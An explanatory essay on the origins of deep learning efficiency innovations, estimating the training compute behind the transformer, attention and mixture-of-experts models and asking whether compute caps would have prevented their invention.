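# Where deep learning's efficiency innovations came from, and how much compute their inventors had

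## What counts as an efficiency innovation, and how its inventors' compute is measured

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers. Since 2012, the amount of computation such a program needs to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a large factor. Researchers found better program designs, better training methods, better data, and code that uses the hardware more fully. Some worked at universities with a few chips, and others at companies with more than a thousand.

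Writers on AI governance have proposed compute caps, which are legal limits on the operations an actor may use or the hardware it may hold. A cap would directly limit the size of AI systems, but its effect on invention is harder to judge. If better algorithms still appeared when nobody could run large experiments, the permitted hardware would gradually become enough for more capable systems. Past inventions offer some evidence about whether they would. Most have a published paper with named authors and some description of the experiments, so we can try to estimate how much compute the inventors used and whether a cap would have stopped them.

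### Training and its costs

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and large language models have billions of them. A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict each token from those before it. The loss measures its prediction error, so a lower loss means a better model. At each step of training, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

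Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Developers run it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many such operations at once, or on similar chips designed for AI. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The compute of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes.

The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from broad, general data. Post-training follows and shapes the model's behaviour or reasoning, for instance with examples of good answers or rewards for correct solutions. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's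 capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT learned from.

An efficiency innovation is any change of method that lowers the resources needed to reach a given level of performance. Many reduce the number of operations. Others keep that number the same but let the chips do the work faster or let more chips share it.

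### Compute-equivalent gain

Innovations are hard to compare because they improve different things and are measured on different tests. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which the old method's training compute must rise to match the new method's result.

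Suppose a model of the old design reaches a loss of 3.0 when trained with 10^20 FLOP, and a model of the new design reaches 2.8 with the same compute. Larger models of the old design reach 2.8 only when trained with 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is 4 × 10^20 divided by 10^20, or 4, which means the new design needs a quarter of the compute to reach a loss of 2.8.

The comparison is fair only if both designs make the best use of their compute, because a badly tuned old model inflates the gain. Davidson and colleagues point out that a gain of 5 on one test does not mean the technique is worth five times the compute in general. For example, a model that has learned to use a calculator improves at arithmetic and perhaps at little else.

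Multiplying the gains from separate innovations can also overstate their combined effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a series of changes to language models one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined changes produced a 7.9-fold improvement. Some gains were about the same at every size tested, while others grew with the size of the training run.

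### Two ways to estimate training operations

Few papers state how many operations their experiments took, so outsiders reconstruct the number. One method starts from the hardware:

training operations = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts the typical figure for large runs at 30 to 50%. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100 GPUs. A V100's peak speed is 125 TFLOP/s, or 125 × 10^12 operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

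The other method starts from the model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. Every pass through the training data counts. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

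The original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, is a useful check on the formula. It had 213 million parameters and, on Epoch AI's reading of the paper, trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens. The formula gives about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The formula includes their roughly 62 million parameters, but the model only looks values up in them, which takes no arithmetic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts both methods in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute and calls the one based on the model's architecture more precise.

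Both kinds of estimate have wide margins of error. Epoch AI treats a well-documented figure as accurate to within a factor of 3, one that rests on an uncertain assumption to within a factor of 10, and a guess from plausible ranges to within a factor of 31.

An invention takes more than one training run. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the development compute for 36 innovations by adding up the compute used in the runs each paper reports, including those that test variants of the idea. For the transformer paper, this gives 4 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly six times Epoch AI's figure for a single training run.

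### Total operations and hardware capacity

A laboratory can be short of compute because it can run too few operations in total or because its hardware capacity, the number of operations per second its chips can perform, is too low. A group with little hardware can still accumulate a large total by running it for a long time. Five of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, introduced in 2022, have a combined capacity of about 5,000 TFLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, they perform around 5 × 10^22 operations in a year, more than twenty times what it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

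Running fewer GPUs for longer is not enough for every invention. ZeRO, a 2019 method for spreading the memory demands of training across many GPUs, took a negligible number of operations, because its inventors could show that it worked without training a model to completion. But they did need many GPUs at once, and Barnett puts their capacity at 50,000 TFLOP/s. A limit on total operations would hardly have affected this work, whereas a hardware limit of 5,000 TFLOP/s would have ruled out the experiments as its inventors ran them.

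Development compute spans so many orders of magnitude that three broad levels are enough to sort it, though the dividing lines are a convention. The times below are for five H100s and the costs are based on $2 per GPU-hour, both at 30% utilisation. That price is within the range that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses for comparable chips.

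| Budget | Development compute | Time to reach the upper limit | Rental cost at the upper limit | Example, with Barnett's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | below 10^21 FLOP | about 8 days | about $1,900 | Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens: 9 × 10^18 |
| Middle | 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP | about 2 years | about $190,000 | Grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model is in use: 1.9 × 10^21 |
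| Large | above 10^23 FLOP | no upper limit | no upper limit | Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens ahead: 3.9 × 10^23 |

For scale, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates that training took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The upper line has a counterpart in European regulation. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as one indication that a model is general-purpose, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Given the margins of error, an invention close to a line could belong on either side of it.

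### Discovery, validation and adoption

Discovery is the first demonstration that a method works, validation is the demonstration that it still works at large scale, and adoption is its use in leading models. The three can happen years apart, in different organisations and with different amounts of compute. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model can learn to fill a gap in the middle of a text as well as to continue it. Barnett estimates that their experiments used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran its own tests, which used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and then used the method in its model DeepSeek-V3.

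A compute cap could still let researchers discover innovations but make it harder to validate them. That would matter a good deal, because small experiments can mislead. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Ho adds that the opposite can happen too. Training on human feedback would plausibly have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2, but it became very important for later, larger models. A group limited to small models might discard such an idea or never learn its value.

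### What the published record leaves out

Authors seldom report the compute used by the failed runs and early exploration behind their published results. Three studies of whole development projects indicate how much this can leave out. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the work of one open developer, found that counting only final training runs would understate the environmental impact by a factor of roughly five. For the speech model Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) put final training at less than 4% of the project's compute. Failed experiments used 10%, and the team discarded 42% of its runs because of bugs, mistaken configurations or poor settings. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that disclosed their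 totals in stock-market filings.

These ratios do not transfer directly to a paper about a method. Such a paper normally reports its comparison runs as well as its best one, so it probably omits a smaller share of the compute used, though nobody has measured how much smaller. But published experiments can also overstate the compute an invention required. Barnett treats them as a lower bound on the compute inventors used, but not on the compute they required, because people with less compute would have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

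Assigning credit for an innovation is as hard as measuring the compute behind it. Researchers move between universities and companies, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes people and ideas flowing both ways between groups with much compute and groups with little. The affiliation on a paper records where its authors worked when they wrote it, which may not be where the idea began. Innovations also build on earlier work. DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction took 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, but it followed a paper from earlier in 2024 whose experiments took more than twice as much, so a count that starts with DeepSeek leaves out most of the compute.

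The most serious gap in Barnett's list is the unpublished work of closed laboratories. Barnett drew the 36 cases from two models with detailed public documentation, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, so the list cannot include methods that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind developed and kept secret. These companies run some of the largest experiments. Developers also tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek produced 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for its model.

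### How large the gain has been

The best-known measurement of the overall gain concerns pretraining. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which the loss falls as parameters and training tokens increase, and in which each passing year has the same effect as adding more of both. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates of improvement combine:

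1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Here T_N and T_D are the times better methods take to double the effective number of parameters and tokens, respectively, and T is the doubling time for effective compute. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times. Later authors often give the period as 2012 to 2023, which is the span of the dataset. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data. Because the gains compound, the total is also very sensitive to the rate. Over nine years, a halving every 14 months yields a gain of about 200 times, and a halving every 5 months yields about 3 million. The physical compute in training runs grew by around a million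 times over the same period, so on the central estimate better methods contributed less than bigger runs.

Two years later Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, questioned all such estimates, including his own. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he reports that their margins of error range from 1.1 times to 300 times a year. Data are scarce because companies rarely disclose training compute and capability tests quickly become outdated. One common method is to compare successive models that reach the same score with less compute, but a single pair can distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

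Ho's 2024 model had a different kind of weakness, because it relied on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating, but he still thinks gains of several times a year are likely because different approaches lead to that conclusion. His best guess is 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

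He also suspects that better data account for much of what researchers have credited to better algorithms. The 2024 model cannot separate the two. A trend across hundreds of models also cannot give a reliable figure for any single invention, because that requires experiments on the invention itself.

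## The transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced at Google in *Attention Is All You Need*. One of the eight authors, Aidan Gomez, listed the University of Toronto as his affiliation but did the work at Google Brain, one of the company's research groups. Attention, the mechanism in the title, already existed, as Gundersen (2025) points out in *A History of Large Language Models*. A university laboratory in Montréal had published it three years earlier. Both groups worked on machine translation and reported their chips and training times, so the compute each used can be estimated fairly well.

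### Attention on a single GPU

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a list of numbers, called its state, at every word. In the neural translation systems of 2014, one recurrent network (the encoder) read the source sentence and condensed it into a list of fixed length. Another (the decoder) wrote the translation from that list. A fifty-word sentence had to fit into as many numbers as a five-word one, and these systems translated long sentences badly.

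One remedy was more hardware. Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google spread a larger network across eight GPUs. An Nvidia tutorial presents attention as the alternative for someone with only one GPU.

Dzmitry Bahdanau came from Jacobs University Bremen to Yoshua Bengio's laboratory at the Université de Montréal as an intern. In a recollection published by Turing Post, he says that he first tried moving two cursors through the source and target sentences, and then thought of letting the decoder learn where to look in the source sentence. His school translation exercises partly inspired the idea, because a translator's gaze shifts back and forth between the two texts. The idea worked on the first try, and the group hurried to publish because they knew Google was somewhat ahead with its eight-GPU model, while theirs still ran on one.

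Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list of numbers h_j for every source word j, describing the word and its surroundings. Before the decoder writes target word i, a small network a compares the decoder's current state s_(i−1) with each h_j and produces a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average c_i:

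e_ij = a(s_(i−1), h_j)

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

The weights change smoothly as the parameters change, so ordinary training can adjust them along with the rest of the model.

The group tested the method on English-to-French translation and measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The model scored 26.75 with attention and 17.82 without it. Longer training raised the attention model's score to 28.45, still below the 33.30 of Moses, a conventional system built from phrase tables. On sentences that contained no words outside the model's vocabulary, the attention model scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 to 35.63.

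The five training runs in the paper took 693 hours, each on a single graphics card. Vaswani and colleagues assume 3.7 TFLOP/s for the K40, an Nvidia chip of the same generation as that card. At that speed, the five runs would have used about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 1% of the upper limit for a small budget. The group's supporters included Calcul Québec and Compute Canada, which provided computing for academic research.

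Similar ideas came earlier. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that change the connections of other networks as they read, and later work showed that these are mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of attention. Turing Post found no evidence that they influenced the Montréal group. Bahdanau thinks attention was inevitable once GPUs were good enough. If he is right, compute did limit this invention, but through the hardware available at the time rather than how much of it any one laboratory had.

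### How self-attention replaces recurrence

The Montréal model still used recurrent networks to read and write. A recurrent network computes its state at word 50 from its state at word 49, which it computes from its state at word 48. A GPU must take these steps one after another, however many calculations it can do in parallel. Developers can process several sentences at once, but memory limits how many.

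Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the eight authors, proposed dropping recurrence and using self-attention, in which each token in a sentence draws information directly from the other tokens in the same sentence. In the smaller of the two main models, a self-attention layer works as follows:

1. A list of 512 numbers, called a vector, represents each token. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model adds a pattern of numbers that marks the token's position. Many later models use rotary position embeddings for this instead.
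2. The layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query and key serve to find relevant tokens, and the value carries the information that a token passes on.
3. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high total indicates a close match.
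4. The layer divides these scores by the square root of d_k, the length of a key, and softmax turns them into weights.
5. The token's output is the weighted sum of all the values.

If Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose a sentence has three tokens and the scaled scores for one of them are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output consists mostly of the first token's value. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from getting too large. If keys have 64 numbers, each with a variance of 1, a dot product has a variance of 64 and a typical size of 8. Scores that large would push almost all the weight onto one token, and the training signal would nearly vanish. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size back to 1.

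Each layer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Because the heads work with shorter vectors, all eight together take about as much computation as one full-sized head. Each layer also passes every token separately through a small conventional network. The encoder and the decoder each have six layers.

A transformer layer processes all tokens in parallel through a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very efficiently. A recurrent layer needs 50 successive steps for a 50-token sentence, while a self-attention layer needs the same number of successive steps whatever the sentence's length. The decoder can also process tokens in parallel during training because the correct translation is already available. The model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the words it has to predict cannot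 affect its predictions. When translating a new sentence, the decoder still generates one token at a time.

Self-attention also takes fewer operations than a recurrent layer on short texts. For n tokens and vectors of length d, the number of operations grows with n² × d for self-attention and n × d² for a recurrent layer. With 50 tokens and vectors of length 512, these products are about 1.3 million and 13 million. Self-attention takes more operations once n exceeds d, and because of the n² term, very long texts require a lot of compute.

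### What the experiments cost

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours and the big model, with 213 million, took 3.5 days. They estimated training compute from the hardware, assuming a speed of 9.5 TFLOP/s per chip. For the big model this gives

8 × 302,400 seconds × 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

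The same method gives 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the base model.

The figure for the big model is more than three times Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count of 7 × 10^18, mostly because it is based on an assumed speed of 9.5 TFLOP/s per chip. Barnett puts the machine's capacity at 84.8 TFLOP/s, or 10.6 per chip, so the assumed speed amounts to 90% utilisation. Epoch AI's count implies about 27%, which is much closer to what developers usually achieve.

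Barnett estimates that all the paper's experiments took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, but cannot have used the paper's own method, which would give 4.6 × 10^19 for just the two big models, one for each language pair. The paper reports twenty configurations for English-to-German, most of them variants of the base model with one feature changed. If each variant took 12 hours, as the base model did, all the translation runs would have taken the machine about 17 days, or roughly 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP by the paper's method. Either total is well within a small budget.

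The paper compares the two transformers with earlier systems on a standard public test. An ensemble in this table combines several separately trained models.

| System | Developer | German BLEU | German compute (FLOP) | French BLEU | French compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL | Google | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | Facebook | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
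| MoE | Google | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| GNMT + RL ensemble | Google | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | Facebook | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | Google | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | Google | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The results are clearer for German, where the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with a fraction of the compute. In French, the base model scored lower than every rival in the table, and the big model's score is somewhat uncertain. The abstract and results table of *Attention Is All You Need* give 41.8, but the paper's text gives 41.0, as does the abstract on Google's research site. A score of 41.0 would still beat every earlier non-ensemble model but would fall just short of two of the ensembles.

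*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) uses these results to estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50. The lower end comes from dividing 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP by the base model's 3.3 × 10^18. The paper attributes the first figure to an ensemble trained for French, but it is the compute used to train the German one. The ratio of 23 does hold for German, where the base model scored higher than the ensemble.

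A more serious problem is that both ends of the range depend on ensembles, which use a lot of compute to improve a score. Facebook's ensemble took eight times the compute of its single model and added about 1 BLEU. The best rival single model was Google's MoE, which the base transformer beat in German with a sixth of the compute and the big transformer beat in French with a fifth. The table therefore supports at least a fivefold efficiency gain on translation. The gain would be 20- to 50-fold only if older designs could not have reached the same scores with less compute than an ensemble.

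Even the lower figure combines savings from doing less computation with savings from keeping the hardware busy. The paper calculates compute from chip time, so a recurrent model's total includes the time its chips spent waiting.

### What Google supplied besides eight GPUs

According to The Japan Times (2023), the project began with a conversation over lunch at Google's headquarters, followed by five months of experiments. The reported runs would have taken only about 17 days on a single machine. The paper's footnote on contributions suggests that the group spent the rest of the time testing other versions of the model. It credits Niki Parmar with "countless model variants" and Llion Jones with further experiments on new ones. Nobody has published how much compute these trials used. One eight-GPU machine running for five months at 30% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10^20 operations,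 so the project would still count as small. Ten such machines would move it into the middle range.

The same footnote lists the work that went into the design. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the way of marking positions. Jones wrote the initial code, and Łukasz Kaiser and Gomez replaced it with a software library, tensor2tensor, which the group said greatly improved the results and "massively" accelerated the research. Few university projects could assign eight people to one model, several of them mainly to software.

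The group also built on Google's earlier translation work. It took its vocabulary method for French and part of its procedure for choosing translations from GNMT, the company's existing neural translation system. Shazeer had led the work on the MoE model, and Uszkoreit had co-written a 2016 paper that used attention without a recurrent network. Barnett's total excludes the compute used for this earlier work. Training a single French GNMT model took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the transformer paper's estimate, more than Barnett's figure for all the transformer experiments combined.

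Google's size also had drawbacks. Former Google scientists and engineers told a columnist that they needed approval for ideas from several layers of management at the time (Advisor Perspectives, 2023). Some important components of the transformer came from universities. Researchers at Toronto had developed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising its data, and researchers at Edinburgh had introduced byte-pair encoding for translation.

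### Validation through GPT and BERT

The 2017 experiments showed that the transformer translated better than earlier systems. The group tried only one other task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, a four-layer transformer scored 91.3, while the best earlier system, a recurrent one, had reached 93.3. Neither task showed what the design could learn from large amounts of general text.

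OpenAI tested that in 2018 with GPT, which used a version of the transformer's decoder. It had 117 million parameters and learned to predict the next token in a collection of books, after which OpenAI adapted it to tasks such as answering questions. Pretraining took about a month on eight GPUs. Later that year Google released BERT, which used the encoder and learned to fill in missing words. The larger version had 340 million parameters and trained for four days on 64 of Google's own AI chips, which took roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Both models beat earlier systems on a range of language tests, which was the first evidence that the transformer was useful well beyond translation, and both still took fairly little compute to train, at less than 10^21 FLOP each.

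Showing that the transformer kept improving with size took far more compute than inventing it. GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in 2019, nearly 50 times Barnett's total for the 2017 transformer paper. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which by the usual formula comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8,000 times Barnett's total. It could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. GPT-4 took about 500,000 times as much compute as the 2017 experiments.

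A cap of 10^21 FLOP per project would have allowed the transformer, GPT and BERT, but not GPT-2. Researchers would have known that the design worked well on many language tasks. They would not have seen it keep improving as compute grew another 10,000-fold, which persuaded companies to base their AI systems on it. That would have been a considerable loss, because later measurements indicate that the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grows with compute.

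### Whether a university group could have found it

A laboratory with a single P100 could have trained the base transformer by processing each batch in smaller portions. Training took 96 GPU-hours, or four days on one chip, and Bahdanau and colleagues had trained most of their models for about five days each. The base model was enough to set a new record in English-to-German translation, and the training data were public. The big transformer took 672 GPU-hours, slightly fewer than the 693 of the five Montréal runs, though on faster chips.

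University researchers also came close to the main idea. Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata at Edinburgh had used self-attention inside a recurrent network in 2016, and Bengio co-wrote a paper on self-attention that appeared a few months before the transformer. But they had not built a whole translation model from it. When Bahdanau read the Google paper, he told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead. He told the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Turing Post's source, that he had lacked the foresight to see attention as a core operation, and he did not mention a shortage of chips.

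The number of trials is the best reason to think that compute mattered. Nineteen experiments the size of the base model take nine and a half days on eight GPUs and 76 days on one. The group needed many trials because the design works well only when several choices are right together. On the German development data, using one head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU, removing dropout lowered it by 1.2, and using two layers instead of six lowered it by 2.1. The base model's lead over the best earlier ensemble was also about 0.9 BLEU. A group with enough compute for only a handful of attempts might have stopped at a version that looked no better than existing systems.

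No university group published the transformer in the three years after attention appeared, but neither did Facebook or Baidu, which had far more hardware. A well-staffed university laboratory with eight GPUs could probably have found it, perhaps a year or two later than Google did. With a single GPU, the laboratory would have needed more luck. A hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s would not have been an obstacle, since it would have allowed nearly sixty machines like the one Google used.

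## Mixture-of-experts models

The transformer spread through language research within about a year of its publication, but the mixture-of-experts model, which university researchers described in 1991, did not bring large gains until 2017, at Google. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many sub-networks, called experts, and in its modern form uses only a few of them on each token. It can therefore hold many more parameters than an ordinary (dense) model while doing the same number of operations per token.

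### The idea before the hardware

Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan at MIT, with Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto, published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* in 1991. They trained several small networks, called experts, alongside a gating network that set the weight given to each expert's answer. An expert that did well on some kind of input got more weight on similar inputs, so the experts specialised. The group tested the design on a small vowel-recognition task. The design saved no computation, because every expert processed every input.

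In 2013, David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever used mixtures as layers inside a deeper network and suggested leaving most of the experts idle. Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montréal and several other groups also looked for ways to switch off parts of a network. According to Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, none of this work had produced a large improvement, for reasons that had much to do with hardware:

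- GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program.
- They work efficiently only on large batches, and dividing a batch among many experts leaves each with a small one.
- Moving data between GPUs is slow compared with calculating on them.
- Extra parameters help most when there is a lot to learn, and earlier studies had used at most 600,000 images.

### How the modern layer works

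A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the small conventional network in a transformer layer with N such networks, each with its own parameters, and adds a router to choose among them. For a token with vector x, the layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights p_1(x) to p_N(x).
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights. This is the top-k choice, and k is often 1, 2 or 8.
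4. Only these experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs E_i(x), each multiplied by its weight:

y = Σ p_i(x) E_i(x), over the k chosen experts

The output depends on the weights, so ordinary training can adjust the router along with the experts.

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It has about 47 billion parameters in total, of which about 13 billion are active on any one token. These two figures reveal how the model divides up. If s is the number of shared parameters, in attention and elsewhere, and e is the number belonging to one expert across all layers, then

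s + 8e = 47 billion

s + 2e = 13 billion

Subtracting gives 6e = 34 billion, so e is about 5.7 billion and s is about 1.7 billion. Training takes about 6 × 13 billion operations per token, as it would for a dense model of 13 billion parameters. But the chips must store all 47 billion parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts.

Routers tend to select the same few experts. Those experts receive more training and improve, so the router selects them even more often. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model without correcting for this, its busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load. With a correction, the figure fell to 1.14, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

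The usual correction is a balancing loss, an extra penalty that the training program minimises along with the prediction error. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used

balancing loss = α × N × Σ f_i P_i

where f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average weight the router gives it, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. With four experts and perfect balance, every f_i and P_i is 1/4 and the penalty is α. If one expert receives every token with full weight, the penalty is 4α.

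Google's later systems also set a capacity, the maximum number of tokens each expert can process per batch. Tokens above the limit skip the layer. Setting the capacity too high wastes memory and computation on unused slots, while lowering it makes more tokens skip the layer.

### Google's experiments, 2017 to 2021

Noam Shazeer worked on all three of the main Google papers, and Hinton, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, also co-wrote the first of them. That paper appeared in January 2017, five months before the transformer, so Shazeer and colleagues put their mixture-of-experts layer between two recurrent layers. They built models with up to 137 billion parameters, using clusters of 16 to 128 K40 GPUs.

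One test used about 829 million words of news. After ten passes through the data, the mixture-of-experts model that used the least computation reached a perplexity of 34.1, compared with 34.7 for the best earlier model. It used 6% as many operations per word but 13% as much GPU time (240 GPU-hours against 1,888), because the operation count omits the computationally heavy output layer and the chips ran at a lower speed. On 100 billion words, a model with 68 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 28.9, compared with 47.0 for a dense model that used about the same computation per word. The largest model did slightly worse, at 29.2.

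In *GShard* (2020), Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues moved the mixture-of-experts layer into the transformer and trained models to translate 100 languages into English. Their largest model had 600 billion parameters and trained for four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU v3 cores, or 22 core-years. It averaged 44.3 BLEU. A dense model with 2.3 billion parameters averaged 36.9 after six weeks on the same number of cores, or 235.5 core-years.

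This tenfold saving in chip time is larger than the saving in arithmetic. By a rough count from the model's dimensions, the 600-billion-parameter model used a little over a billion parameters per token, about half as many as the dense one. Much of the remaining saving came from keeping the chips busier, because splitting the dense model's layers across so many devices left the devices idle much of the time. A smaller mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion parameters also beat the dense model, scoring 39.0 after about 6 core-years on 128 cores.

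Fedus and colleagues simplified the router in the Switch Transformer, which sends each token to just one expert. Shazeer and colleagues had supposed that a router could learn only by comparing at least two. On 32 TPU v3 cores, a Switch model with 64 experts matched T5-Base, a dense Google model of 223 million parameters, in a seventh of the training time. The largest Switch model had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts, one per core. It reached a given loss four times as fast as T5-XXL, a dense model of 11 billion parameters.

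Training at this size was still unreliable. Lepikhin and colleagues left a trillion-parameter model out of their results because of numerical problems. The 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch model trained stably, but a 395-billion-parameter version that did nearly ten times as much computation per token was sometimes unstable.

### Later work at universities and smaller developers

Google's software required the size of each expert's batch in advance, so it needed a capacity limit. In 2022, researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Google published MegaBlocks, which removed that limit on GPUs. It combines the experts' uneven batches into one large matrix calculation that skips the empty blocks, so it drops no tokens and needs little padding. As with ZeRO, short runs are enough to test it.

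Mistral made Mixtral, a strong mixture-of-experts model, freely available but did not publish how much compute it used. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released OLMoE (2024) along with its training data, code and records, which let outside researchers study how the experts specialised during training.

Another line of work changed the size of the experts. Suppose a layer picks two of eight experts, which allows 28 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and having the layer pick eight of the resulting 32 keeps the number of active parameters the same but allows about 10.5 million combinations. In 2024, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues, a mostly Polish group, worked out how loss depends on this splitting as well as on model size and data. They concluded that it is almost never best to make experts as large as the network they replace, which was the usual choice.

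DeepSeek used the same idea in DeepSeekMoE (2024) and added shared experts that process every token, so that the other experts do not each have to learn common knowledge. It began with models of about 2 billion parameters and then trained one of 16 billion. Barnett estimates the development compute at 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP, just inside the large range.

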